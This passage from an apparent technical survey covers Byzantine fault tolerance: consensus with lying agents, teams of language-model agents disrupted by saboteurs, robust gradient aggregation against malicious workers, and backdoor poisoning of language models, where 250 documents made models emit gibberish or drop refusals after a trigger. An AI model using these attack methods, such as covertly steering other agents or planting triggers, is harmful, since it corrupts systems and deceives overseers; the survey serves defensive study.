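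A trusted server can then search for a point that lies on at least three of the four lines. The three honest lines meet at (1, 2), and no other point qualifies, because any three lines include at least two honest ones, which meet only there. The number n − 2f comes from the same argument in general. Any n − f reports that agree with each other include at least n − 2f honest ones, and these are enough to determine the answer. With only three sensors, one of them lying, every pair of lines could meet at a different point, and the server would have no way to identify the correct one.

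Honest agents can be sure of the exact answer only if the same point minimises each of their costs, which is a demanding condition. To show this, Gupta and Vaidya compare a run in which everyone is honest with a run in which agent i is a liar but reports the same cost as before. An exact algorithm receives the same reports in both runs, so it must output the same x, and this x must minimise the total cost both with and without agent i's share. The slope of agent i's cost must therefore be zero at x, and the same argument applies to every other agent. Sensors observing the same object can meet this condition, but people who live in different places and want to minimise their own travel usually cannot.

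Designers can sometimes create redundancy by giving each cost function to several agents, as Su and Vaidya (2015) do in *Byzantine Multi-Agent Optimization-Part II*. If one agent may lie, giving each function to three agents lets the two honest holders outvote the liar. A function known to only one agent is lost if that agent lies. The method suits computing jobs that an organisation can copy, but not private preferences. With three agents per function, it takes about three times the work.

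Real sensors are also noisy, so their measurements never match exactly. *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (Liu, Gupta and Vaidya, 2021) relaxes the condition by letting the optimum move by up to some distance r when up to f agents are removed from any group of n − f. An algorithm can then get within 2r of the right answer. Without this relaxed condition, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee an error of at most r. Suppose four thermometers would read 20.0, 20.1, 20.2 and 20.3 degrees if all were honest. Dropping one reading from any three moves their average by at most 0.083 degrees, so if one thermometer lies, an algorithm can keep the error to about 0.17 degrees or less, whatever that thermometer reports.

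Practical algorithms may tolerate fewer liars than these conditions allow. Gupta, Doan and Vaidya (2020), in *Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Decentralized Optimization under Minimal Redundancy*, analyse agents that work without a server. Each agent repeatedly discards the f estimates farthest from its own, moves towards the rest, and then returns to the nearest point that minimises its own cost. With 2f-redundant costs, the estimates approach the exact answer at a geometric rate if

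f/(n − f) < (1 − √(1 + λ/μ))²

Here λ measures how strongly the honest agents' average cost curves upwards, and μ limits how fast the slope of any honest agent's cost can change. The ratio λ/μ is at most 1, so the right side never exceeds 0.172. Even in the best case, this proof requires at least seven agents to tolerate one liar, and at λ/μ = 0.5 it requires at least 21.

### Networks where agents hear only their neighbours

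The methods so far assume that every agent can communicate with every other agent or with a trusted server. Robots and sensors often reach only those nearby. The Weighted Mean-Subsequence-Reduced algorithm, or W-MSR, lets each agent work from its neighbours' values alone. In each round, an agent does the following:

1. It discards the f highest of the neighbours' values above its own, or all of them if there are fewer than f.
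2. It discards the f lowest of the values below its own in the same way.
3. It moves to a weighted average of its own value and those that remain.

If each agent has at most f lying neighbours, the honest agents' values never leave the range in which they started. An agent keeps a lie above every honest value only if it has discarded f other values at least as high. Those values would also be lies, so the agent would have at least f + 1 lying neighbours, which contradicts the assumption.

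The honest agents can stay in this range and still converge to the wrong value, because a liar can influence where they settle. Suppose that three of the four agents are honest and start at 0, 1 and 2, while the fourth keeps sending 3. With f = 1 and equal weights, the honest agents move to 1, 1.5 and 1.5 after one round and then converge to 1.5, although the average of their starting values was 1. If the liar instead copies the highest honest value in every round, they converge to 1.6.

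On some networks, the filter itself prevents agreement, even when nobody lies. Suppose one group of five agents starts at 0 and another group of five starts at 1. Each agent communicates with everyone in its own group and with one partner in the other. With f = 1, every agent discards its partner's value, because its four other neighbours all agree with it. The groups remain at 0 and 1 forever, although plain averaging would have brought them together. This network is well connected, since five agents would have to be removed to disconnect the rest. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* (2022) uses a similar example to show that good connectivity is not enough for W-MSR.

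Whether W-MSR reaches agreement depends on the network's robustness. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside that group. If r is large enough, the filter cannot remove all of those neighbours' values. According to *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017), W-MSR reaches agreement on any (2f + 1)-robust network when each agent has at most f malicious neighbours. For f = 1 this condition requires 3-robustness, and the network of two groups is only 1-robust. The condition cannot be weakened to 2f-robustness, because for every f > 0 W-MSR fails on some 2f-robust network.

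When the whole network has at most f liars and each sends the same value to all its neighbours, the exact condition is (f + 1, f + 1)-robustness. A network is (r, s)-robust if, for any two non-empty groups of agents with no members in common, either every agent in one of the groups has at least r neighbours outside its own group, or at least s agents across the two groups do.

### Language models trying to agree on a number

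Engineers now build teams of language models that exchange messages and must reach a joint decision. They give each model its goal in a prompt but don't program its update rule, so no consensus theorem applies directly.

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested such teams on a simple game. Each agent starts with a random number between 0 and 50. In every round it proposes a whole number, gives a reason, and votes to stop or continue. The game ends when two thirds of the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. The team succeeds if all honest agents end with the same number and at least one of them started with it. No number is better than any other, so the agents have no reason to insist on their own.

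Even without saboteurs, the agents succeeded in only 41.6% of 600 games. The larger model, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of its games, and the smaller, Qwen3-8B, in 15.8%. The success rate across both models fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen. Mentioning that saboteurs might exist reduced the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four Byzantine agents to eight honest Qwen3-14B agents and ran 25 games with each number. Consensus collapsed with even one Byzantine agent, although it is theoretically possible with up to three in this setting. Most of these games ran out of time without agreement, and the agents rarely stopped at an invalid result.

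The prompt may have contributed to this, since it gave the honest agents two conflicting conditions for winning. In one line, all agents had to propose the same value, which a single saboteur can prevent, and in another, only the honest agents had to. The saboteurs were also weaker than the theory allows, since they had to send the same message to everyone.

Anand and Pappas tried using a classical filter to help agents agree in a similar game. They used 15 honest agents running Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, and instructed the saboteurs to pull some agents towards high numbers and others towards low ones. Before each agent saw the proposals, the filter removed the f highest and the f lowest. In sets of ten games, the unfiltered agents agreed seven times with no saboteurs, once with two and three times with four. With the filter, they agreed in all ten games with either two or four saboteurs.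 As before, the unfiltered games that failed did so because the agents did not reach agreement.

The filter can still work when f is set higher than the true number of saboteurs. When Anand and Pappas set f to 6 while the true number was 0, 2 or 4, all 30 filtered games succeeded, compared with 11 of 30 unfiltered ones. Setting f too high discards honest proposals too, but the few left in the middle are close together, which makes agreement easier.

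With 15 honest agents, the condition n > 3f permits at most seven saboteurs, but the filter worked with more. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers the worst possible liar, because these saboteurs proposed extreme numbers that the filter removes automatically. Anand and Pappas note that a cleverer saboteur could propose numbers within the honest range. On a network with fewer links, honest agents agreed without the filter in most games with up to four saboteurs, and the filter helped little.

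### Agreeing on a wrong answer

In the number game, any honest number is acceptable as long as the agents share it. When agents debate an exam question, they can agree on a wrong answer even without a saboteur. In *From Debate to Decision* (2026), agents debated 1,963 questions on which their first answers differed. By the third round, they had unanimously agreed on a wrong answer to 469 of them (23.9%). Agents would have answered some of these questions wrongly without a debate, because most of the first answers may already have been wrong. But Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) found in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* that debate can itself lower accuracy, even when stronger models outnumber weaker ones. Models often gave up correct answers in response to their peers' reasoning.

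A saboteur can exploit this readiness to agree. CP-WBFT, a defence against saboteurs, gives more influence to answers from agents that report high confidence, so a saboteur can gain influence by claiming to be certain. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* proposes an alternative, Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), in which each agent scores its neighbours' answers itself. The agent then discards up to f answers that score lower than its own and revises its own answer using the rest. SAC removes at most f neighbours per round, where W-MSR may remove 2f, so an (f + 1)-robust network is enough to keep information flowing.

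The table gives the average accuracy of the strong honest agents before and after six rounds of discussion, on networks where everyone can communicate. Each team of seven had four strong honest agents, two weak honest ones and one saboteur that claimed full confidence, except the team in the last row, which had four strong agents and three saboteurs.

| Questions | Strong model | Weak model | With CP-WBFT | With SAC |
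|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 from MATH | GPT-4o mini | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
| 30 on common sense | GPT-5 | GPT-4o | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 68% → 47% | 68% → 72% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Qwen3-4B | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% |
| HMMT 2025 | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |

When CP-WBFT failed, the agents agreed on wrong answers. In the first four rows, strong and weak agents ended with almost the same accuracy, as one would expect if they had adopted the same answers. SAC prevented most of this damage, and on MATH-500 it also raised the weak agents' accuracy from 42% to 55%.

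SAC tolerated three saboteurs among seven agents, more than n > 3f allows, because agents can check a mathematical answer for themselves. In the number game and in Su and Vaidya's problem, an agent knows the others' starting numbers or cost functions only from their reports. But the four GPT-5.6 Sol agents had answered every question correctly before they communicated, so discussion could not improve their accuracy, and it lowered it even with SAC.

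In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025), up to nine "worker" models answer a question independently, and separate "evaluator" models score each answer on five criteria. The system takes the geometric median of each answer's scores and picks the answer with the highest result. On 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, this method got 71 right. Two voting rules in which a leader proposes an answer got 64 and 50, but Jo and Park simulated these rules by assuming the leader would propose an answer of a particular rank.

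For one question, the experiment kept eight honest evaluators and gradually added dishonest ones, which gave full marks to a saboteur's answer and zero to all others. The system chose a correct answer with up to six dishonest evaluators, but with seven it chose the saboteur's. The honest evaluators still agreed, because they all calculate the same median from the same scores, but they agreed on a wrong answer. Eight of the fifteen evaluators were honest, so an honest majority does not guarantee that the best answer ranks first. Even with one dishonest evaluator, the honest ones had ranked a wrong answer above one of the correct ones.

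### How far the experiments bear on learning dynamics

These teams are learning dynamics in a loose sense. The agents repeatedly act, read each other's messages and revise their choices, but the models themselves do not change during a game, and the agents get no feedback on how well they are doing. The experiments therefore provide evidence about whether groups settle and whether they settle on the truth, but not about regret or long-run learning from payoffs.

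The classical theorem guarantees only that some algorithm reaches agreement when n > 3f. If a team of prompted models fails in this range, the models are not behaving like such an algorithm. Adding a filter does not fully fix this, because the model still decides what to do with the filtered proposals and may not average them. The proof therefore does not cover Anand and Pappas's successes, which are experimental results.

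Their samples are also small. At 95% confidence, ten successes in ten games are compatible with a true success rate as low as 72%, and three in ten with anything from 11% to 60%. Both number games used small models, so their success rates are a poor guide to how the best current models would do. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that a capable model can still abandon correct answers if the rule for combining answers relies on the wrong signal.

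A larger difference from the theory is that experiments cover only the liars someone has tried, whereas a proof covers every possible one. Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion from Within*, placed one trained insider in a group with three agents running Qwen3.5-9B. Agreement in a number game fell from 46% to 14%. Accuracy in debates on MMLU-Pro fell from 69% to 25%, mostly because the honest majority settled on a wrong answer. With the defenses W-MSR, SAC and CP-WBFT, debate accuracy under attack was 46%, 37% and 32%, respectively.

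In the number game, SAC reduced agreement from 46% to 25% even without an attack, much as the W-MSR filter keeps the two honest groups apart in the example above. CP-WBFT raised agreement to 72% without an attack, but under attack agreement was 14%, the same as with no defence. Training the honest agents to keep their original answers under pressure was the most effective defence and brought debate accuracy under attack back to 69%. Ju and colleagues did not test an insider trained against these hardened agents.

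## Training a shared neural network with malicious workers

In distributed training, many machines called workers compute updates to a single model, and a trusted server combines them. Every worker receives the same model from the server, so the honest ones cannot disagree as they did in the previous section. But the server must combine updates in every round, and each update has as many dimensions as the model has parameters. Malicious workers can exploit both the repeated rounds and the number of dimensions.

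### Gradient descent with many workers

A neural network has d adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training searches for parameters x that make the loss Q(x), the average error on the training data, small. The gradient ∇Q(x) is the vector of the loss's slopes, one for each parameter, and gradient descent repeatedly takes a small step in the opposite direction. With n workers, a round goes as follows:

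1. The server sends the current parameters xₜ to all workers.
2. Each honest worker i estimates the gradient from a small random batch of its own data and returns the estimate Vᵢ.
3. The server combines the estimates with a rule F and sets xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − γₜF(V₁, …, Vₙ), where γₜ is the step size.

The usual rule for combining gradients is the plain average, which gives a single malicious worker full control of the result. Suppose nine honest gradients add up to S, and the tenth worker wants the average to be some vector U. It sends 10U − S, and the average of all ten is U. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that every weighted sum with fixed nonzero weights has this weakness. The paper assumes that malicious workers know the rule and the honest gradients, and can coordinate.

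### Krum and median-type rules

A natural alternative is to pick the submitted gradient with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. This works against one malicious worker but not two. One can submit a vector far enough away to pull the average of all the submissions far from the honest gradients. The other can submit that average, which the rule picks because the total squared distance is smallest there.

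Blanchard and colleagues' rule, Krum, therefore ignores gradients that are far from the others. Each gradient's score is the sum of its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, and the server uses the gradient with the lowest score. Krum requires n ≥ 2f + 3, so each score includes at least f + 1 neighbours. A malicious gradient has at most f − 1 other malicious gradients among its neighbours, so at least two are honest. If it is far from the honest gradients, those two distances give it a high score.

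Other rules use the coordinatewise or geometric median of the submissions. The filter for high-dimensional averages could also serve as F, but Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) note in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* that such spectral methods take time of order d² or more, which is too slow for large models. Krum's running time grows only linearly with d, but quadratically with n.

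An aggregate that stays within the range of the honest gradients can still point in the wrong direction. In an example from *Fall of Empires* (2019), three honest workers report slopes of −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 for one parameter, which average 0.1, and two malicious workers report −4 and −2. The median of all five is −0.1, which is one of the honest values but has the opposite sign to the honest average.

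### What (α, f)-Byzantine resilience proves

Blanchard and colleagues define a property that rules out such wrong steps on average. Let g be the true gradient and E[F] the expected output of the rule. The rule is (α, f)-Byzantine resilient, for an angle α below 90 degrees, if whatever f malicious workers send,

⟨E[F], g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α)‖g‖² > 0

and if the second to fourth moments of the output stay within limits set by those of the honest gradients. The first condition makes the average step go downhill. The second prevents the individual steps from varying so wildly that the average becomes irrelevant.

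Krum has this property if the honest gradients are accurate enough. Let σ, the noise, be the typical distance of an honest estimate from g. Then Krum is resilient with sin α = ησ/‖g‖, as long as this is below 1. The factor η depends on n and f. For 39 workers, nine of them malicious, η ≈ 18, so σ must be less than about one eighteenth of ‖g‖. If the noise from a single training example is ten times ‖g‖, each honest worker needs a batch of about 33,000 examples.

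Blanchard and colleagues prove that, under further conditions on the loss and the step sizes, the gradient converges to zero with a resilient rule. But the gradient shrinks as training approaches a flat region, while the noise usually does not, so the accuracy condition eventually fails. They therefore interpret the result as showing that training reaches an "almost flat" region, where the gradient is no larger than about ησ. For a convex loss, this region lies around the minimum, but a neural network's loss has many flat regions, and the proof does not establish which one training reaches or how well the model works there.

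*Fall of Empires* shows that Krum can select a malicious vector when the noise is too large for Krum's guarantee to hold. All malicious workers send the same vector, the honest average multiplied by a small negative number. The distances between these copies are zero, while noise keeps the honest gradients far apart. If Krum selects one of the copies, the update moves uphill on the loss.

### Convergence to a useless model

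El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018) argue in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* that "convergence is not enough". Their attack exploits the fact that two vectors can be the same distance apart whether they differ slightly in every coordinate or greatly in just one.

Suppose a network has d parameters and each coordinate of an honest gradient has noise of standard deviation s. An honest gradient then lies about s√d from the true gradient. A vector that matches the honest average except in one coordinate, where it is off by s√d, is no farther from the true gradient. For a network with 80,000 parameters, √d is about 283, so the error in that coordinate can be about 283 standard deviations.

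Krum can allow an even larger error, because malicious workers can lower each other's scores by sending identical vectors. Suppose there are 30 honest workers and 27 malicious ones, and each malicious worker sends the honest average with an error γ added to one coordinate. Krum scores each vector by adding up the squared distances to its 28 nearest neighbours, then selects the vector with the lowest score. A malicious vector has 26 identical neighbours at distance zero and two honest neighbours, for a score of about 2(ds² + γ²). An honest vector has 28 honest neighbours at a squared distance of about 2ds² each, for a score of about 56ds². Krum therefore selects a malicious vector as long as γ² is below about 27ds², which allows an error of about 1,470 times the normal noise. The malicious workers do not need to see the honest gradients, because they can estimate the average from their own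 data.

Over many rounds, these errors push the parameters into regions that normal training rarely visits, and some of those regions are flat. For instance, a common type of hidden unit outputs zero whenever its input is negative. If the attack makes a unit's input negative for every training example, the data gradient for its incoming weights is zero, and ordinary training cannot make the unit active again. This outcome is consistent with the convergence proofs, since training can settle in such a region as they predict.

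El Mhamdi and colleagues tested the attack on two standard image tasks, handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). On MNIST, with the example's 30 honest and 27 malicious workers, they stopped the attack after 50 rounds. By then, the models produced by Krum and by a version of the geometric median were so poor that 950 more rounds without an attack did not repair them. On CIFAR-10, with 21 honest and 18 malicious workers, they continued the attack throughout training. After 1,000 rounds, Krum's accuracy was down by 33%, and the geometric median rule had produced no useful model.

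A third rule, Brute, averages the n − f gradients that lie closest together. It kept its accuracy on CIFAR-10 with six honest and five malicious workers, but it has to compare every subset of n − f gradients. With 57 workers, 27 of them malicious, a single round would take more than five months at a billion subsets a second. El Mhamdi and colleagues also state that one malicious worker is enough to make training under any rule known at the time produce a useless model, but these experiments used between 5 and 27 malicious workers.

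### Bulyan

Their remedy, Bulyan, adds a check on each coordinate to an existing rule such as Krum:

1. It applies the existing rule repeatedly, each time setting aside the chosen gradient, until it has selected n − 2f gradients.
2. For each coordinate, it finds the median of the selected values and averages the n − 4f values closest to that median.

Bulyan requires n ≥ 4f + 3, so its first step selects at least 2f + 3 gradients. At most f of these are malicious, so the median of each coordinate lies between honest values. With 39 workers and nine attackers, the first step keeps 21 gradients and the second averages three values per coordinate. If a malicious gradient with one extreme value passes the first step, that value will not be among the three averaged for its coordinate.

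El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that each coordinate of Bulyan's output is within order σ/√d of the honest workers' values. Since σ/√d equals s, the attacker's leeway in one coordinate shrinks from at least s√d to about the level of ordinary noise. But Bulyan tolerates just under a quarter of workers being malicious, compared with just under half for Krum.

In tests with 30 honest and nine malicious workers, Bulyan matched the accuracy of averaging only the honest gradients on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. On MNIST, Krum and the median rule failed at a high learning rate, and at a fifth of that rate they withstood the attack but learned very slowly. Without attackers, Bulyan learned more slowly than averaging when batches were small, but the difference was minor with at least about 24 images per batch on MNIST and 36 on CIFAR-10. The networks were small by current standards, and the experiments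 matter mainly because they showed that a model could be useless even though a convergence theorem applied.

Bulyan limits the error in each coordinate but not the combined harm from many small errors. An error of s in each of the d coordinates gives a total error of s√d = σ, as large as the total noise in an honest gradient. Karimireddy and colleagues describe later attacks that exploit this. In the attack called "a little is enough", malicious workers estimate the mean and standard deviation of the honest gradients and shift every coordinate by a small multiple of the standard deviation. The shift doesn't look suspicious in any single round, but it accumulates because its direction is consistent.

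### When honest workers hold different data

The methods so far assume that all honest workers draw data from the same source. Hospitals or phones that train a shared model have different data, so their gradients differ even without noise. Suppose all workers are honest, just over half hold the value +1, and the rest hold −1. The average is close to 0, but Krum and the median return +1.

Karimireddy and colleagues devised an attack called mimic, in which every malicious worker copies the gradient of one chosen honest worker. No filter can remove the copies, because they are genuine gradients, but they make that worker's data count several times. To counter the attack, Karimireddy and colleagues randomly group the gradients into small buckets, average each bucket, and apply a robust aggregation rule to the averages, which differ less from each other than the original gradients do. However,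 a single malicious gradient spoils its whole bucket. With two gradients per bucket and a fifth of the workers malicious, up to about two fifths of the buckets may be spoiled.

The table gives test accuracy on MNIST when workers hold different data. The first two columns of figures are for 20 honest workers, with some digits much rarer than others. The last two are for 25 workers, five of them malicious, with the digits balanced.

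| Rule | No attackers | No attackers, with buckets | Mimic | Mimic, with buckets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8% | 98.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Coordinatewise median | 80.4% | 95.6% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 97.3% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

Centred clipping starts from a guess of the average and limits how far any one gradient can move the result from that guess. The plain average did well here only because the attackers sent genuine gradients. It has no protection against an attacker who sends arbitrary vectors.

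### The error floor and the breakdown point

No aggregation rule can fully solve this problem, because a malicious worker can behave exactly like an honest one with unusual data. Suppose ten workers are training a model with a single parameter θ, and two of them are malicious. Two workers report the loss ½(θ − z)², two others report ½θ², and the remaining six report ½cθ², where c measures how strongly their loss depends on θ. The server cannot tell which of the two pairs is lying. The honest workers' average loss is smallest at 2z/(2 + 6c) if the second pair is lying, and at 0 if the first pair is.

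When c = 1, these two answers are z/4 apart, so any output is at least z/8 from one of them. When c = 0.01, they are 0.97z apart. The six other workers now barely affect the best choice of θ, so in effect there are two honest workers and two malicious ones, even though 80% of all the workers are honest.

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, build a general limit from examples of this form. They describe the differences among honest workers by two constants, G and B, such that for all x

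average over honest i of ‖∇Qᵢ(x) − ∇Q(x)‖² ≤ G² + B²‖∇Q(x)‖²

where Qᵢ is the loss on worker i's data and Q is now the average loss of the honest workers. G measures the disagreement that may remain at the best model, and B the disagreement that grows with the gradient. For every algorithm, they prove, there are losses on which the excess over the lowest possible honest loss is at least

(G²/8μ) · f/(n − (2 + B²)f)

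where μ is a lower limit on how strongly Q curves upwards. The bound holds however long training runs. It also implies a breakdown point: if the malicious share f/n reaches 1/(2 + B²), no algorithm can guarantee any limit on the error. In the example, B² approaches 3 as c approaches 0, so the breakdown point falls to one fifth, exactly the share of liars. With 100 workers and B² = 3, the factor f/(n − 5f) is 0.2 for ten malicious workers and 3.8 for nineteen.

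When Allouah and colleagues gave each of ten honest workers images of only one digit, all four robust rules they tried failed once more than a quarter of the workers were malicious. Earlier theory, which assumed B = 0, had put the breakdown point higher, at one half.

### How close training can get

Robust training comes close to this limit. A rule is (f, κ)-robust if the squared distance between its output and the honest average is at most κ times the average squared deviation of the honest inputs from that average, whatever the malicious workers send. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, point out that training with such a rule is just gradient descent with an inexact gradient, a problem that optimisation theory had already studied. If honest workers report exact gradients, the squared error of the server's gradient is at most

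κG² + κB²‖∇Q‖²

As long as this is smaller than ‖∇Q‖², the server still moves downhill. When the two are equal, malicious workers can cancel the true gradient. This happens at ‖∇Q‖² = κG²/(1 − κB²), which is the error floor up to a constant. No rule can have κ below f/(n − 2f), and with this value the requirement κB² < 1 becomes f/n < 1/(2 + B²), which is again the breakdown point.

The choice of rule therefore matters because it determines κ. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, calculate new bounds on κ for Krum and for MultiKrum, a popular variant that averages several of the lowest-scoring gradients. With one malicious worker among 100, the smallest possible κ is about 0.01. Krum's κ is at least 0.98, because Krum uses one gradient and discards the other 99. For MultiKrum averaging 99 gradients, their bounds place κ between 0.04 and 1.33. A form of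 centred clipping analysed by Gaucher and colleagues achieves 0.02 in this case, about twice the minimum.

### What momentum can and cannot remove

Honest workers usually estimate gradients from small batches, and malicious workers can hide in the resulting noise as well as in the differences between data sets. Worker momentum reduces the noise. Instead of its latest gradient gₜ, each honest worker sends a running average,

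mₜ = βmₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)gₜ

With β = 0.9, this averages over roughly the last ten batches. If the model changes little in that time, the variance of the noise falls by a factor of about 19. Malicious vectors must then lie closer to the honest average to go unnoticed. Averaging does not remove the differences caused by workers holding different data, because those differences are the same in every round.

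Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, prove this distinction for losses that need not be convex. Let σ² now be the variance of the noise in one worker's gradient. Without momentum, the average squared gradient over T rounds approaches a floor of order

κ(σ² + G²)/(1 − κB²)

With momentum over a window that lengthens as √T, the σ² term disappears but the G² term remains. Matching lower bounds, proved by constructing a rule that satisfies the robustness condition but errs in the same direction every round, show that the analysis cannot be improved for rules about which only κ is known. A particular rule may still do better on particular data.

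Their experiments with 17 workers on MNIST are consistent with this. Momentum brought the robust rules close to plain averaging when workers had similar data but used one image per batch. It made almost no difference when workers had very different data and used 64 images per batch, and the robust rules fell short of plain averaging even without attackers. With four malicious workers, momentum helped against all three attacks tested, both on MNIST and with a larger network on CIFAR-10, but the robust rules never matched averaging the honest workers alone.

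*Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) finds the same limit for Muon, a newer optimiser that orthogonalises the momentum before each step. The error bound for Muon contains a term for differences between workers, and no choice of step size or momentum removes that term.

The floor vanishes if G is zero, meaning that one model is optimal for every honest worker. This condition resembles the 2f-redundancy that makes exact answers possible in distributed optimisation. Karimireddy and colleagues argue that large networks often meet it because they have enough parameters to fit everyone's data. Honest gradients then all shrink towards zero during training, so a malicious gradient increasingly stands out. Their proof still requires B² to be small compared with the inverse of the malicious share, and for a network it guarantees only convergence to a point where the gradient is zero.

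### False data instead of false gradients

An attacker may not need to control a worker, because false training data also produce false gradients. For example, if a model predicts a single number θ and has the loss ½(θ − y)² on an example with label y, the gradient is θ − y, so an attacker who wants the gradient to be v can supply the label θ − v. Bareilles and colleagues cite work suggesting that gradient attacks and data poisoning are equivalent more generally, which would make robust aggregation relevant to training on a single machine too.

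The equivalence has limits in practice. A data set of digits allows only ten labels, and, unlike a malicious worker, someone who plants data in advance cannot adapt it to the model's parameters in each round. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) concludes that Byzantine failures harm generalisation (the model's performance on new data) more than data poisoning does.

### Targeted poisoning

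All the guarantees above concern average loss, so they ensure little about behavior on rare inputs. In a backdoor attack, the attacker trains the model to misbehave only when the input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. If the trigger appears in one of every million inputs, a model that fails on all of them loses only 0.0001 percentage points of accuracy. Training converges and the model scores well on ordinary tests, but the attacker can still make it fail by using the trigger. Karimireddy and colleagues explicitly exclude such attacks from their analysis.

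Language models are exposed to poisoning because they learn from vast amounts of public text. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of that text, which would make larger models harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens (words or word fragments) per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half as much text and on twice as much. For each of these eight combinations, they added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data and repeated every run with three random seeds, for 72 models in total.

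Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues counted it as successful if perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, rose by more than 50. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

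The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. The backdoor also appeared at a similar stage of training in models of all sizes, after they had been trained on a similar number of poisoned documents.

The pattern also held for attacks that did not produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues resumed the training of an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share between 0.1% and 5%, and success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples seen. In a third set of experiments, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed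 how many poisoned examples the attack needed. The models still refused when given a similar but incorrect trigger, so someone testing them without the exact phrase would probably not notice the attack.

### Why a fraction is the wrong measure here

Under a guarantee that tolerates ε = 0.1% false data, an attacker could supply about 7,000 documents of this length to the smallest model and about 155,000 to the largest, but 250 were enough for both. To exclude 250 documents, a designer would have to keep the share of false data below 0.00016% for the largest model, and even lower for any model trained on more text.

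Such a small ε gives a strong guarantee about averages. For data with bounded variance, the error floor of order σ√ε would be about 0.001σ. The backdoor is compatible with this guarantee because it affects almost none of the text that determines the average. Clean text does not contain the trigger, so nearly all documents that contain it are poisoned, however large the data set is. This probably explains why more clean data did not dilute the attack. The ε-greedy learner failed for a similar reason when six false rewards made up nearly all its data on the better arm.

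A limit on the number of poisoned documents, like the corruption budget C in bandit problems, describes this threat better than a limit on their fraction of the training data. But the figure of 250 documents is an experimental result for one behaviour, not a theorem, and the experiments only cover models of up to 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours, such as harmful actions by an agent in particular circumstances, would require more documents.

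It is also uncertain how long backdoors last. In the language-switching experiments, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed in. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted at the start survive the full safety training that follows in practice, and they call earlier evidence on this inconclusive. Removing suspicious documents before training may help, but they cite a method by Bouaziz and colleagues that teaches a model a secret response to a prompt when neither appears in the training text.

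## Learning in games when players depart from the algorithm

In a game, each player pursues its own payoff, whereas honest workers in distributed training share a goal that malicious workers sabotage. A player may abandon its assigned algorithm for ordinary reasons. For example, a firm might override its pricing program during a sale, or a bidder might deviate in the hope of profiting from a rival's predictable reactions. Tsuchiya and colleagues study algorithms that reach equilibrium unusually fast when everyone follows them, and work out how much of that speed remains when players deviate.

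### Predicting the next payoffs

The regret of exponential weights grows as √T because its guarantee covers any sequence of payoffs. Two learners that both adjust gradually face an easier problem, since the opponent's next strategy will resemble its last one. Optimistic follow-the-regularized-leader takes advantage of this. In round t it picks the mixed strategy x that maximises

⟨x, g₁ + … + gₜ₋₁ + mₜ⟩ + H(x)/η

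Here gₛ lists the payoff that each action would have earned in round s, and mₜ is a prediction of gₜ. H(x) is the entropy of x, which is largest when x spreads its probability evenly, and η is the learning rate. The usual prediction is that the last payoffs will recur, so mₜ = gₜ₋₁ and the algorithm counts the latest round twice. With mₜ = 0, it reduces to exponential weights.

Suppose each player in a zero-sum game has k actions and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. For a fixed η, the first player's regret is at most about

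(ln k)/η + η Σₜ ‖gₜ − gₜ₋₁‖² − (1/4η) Σₜ ‖xₜ₊₁ − xₜ‖²

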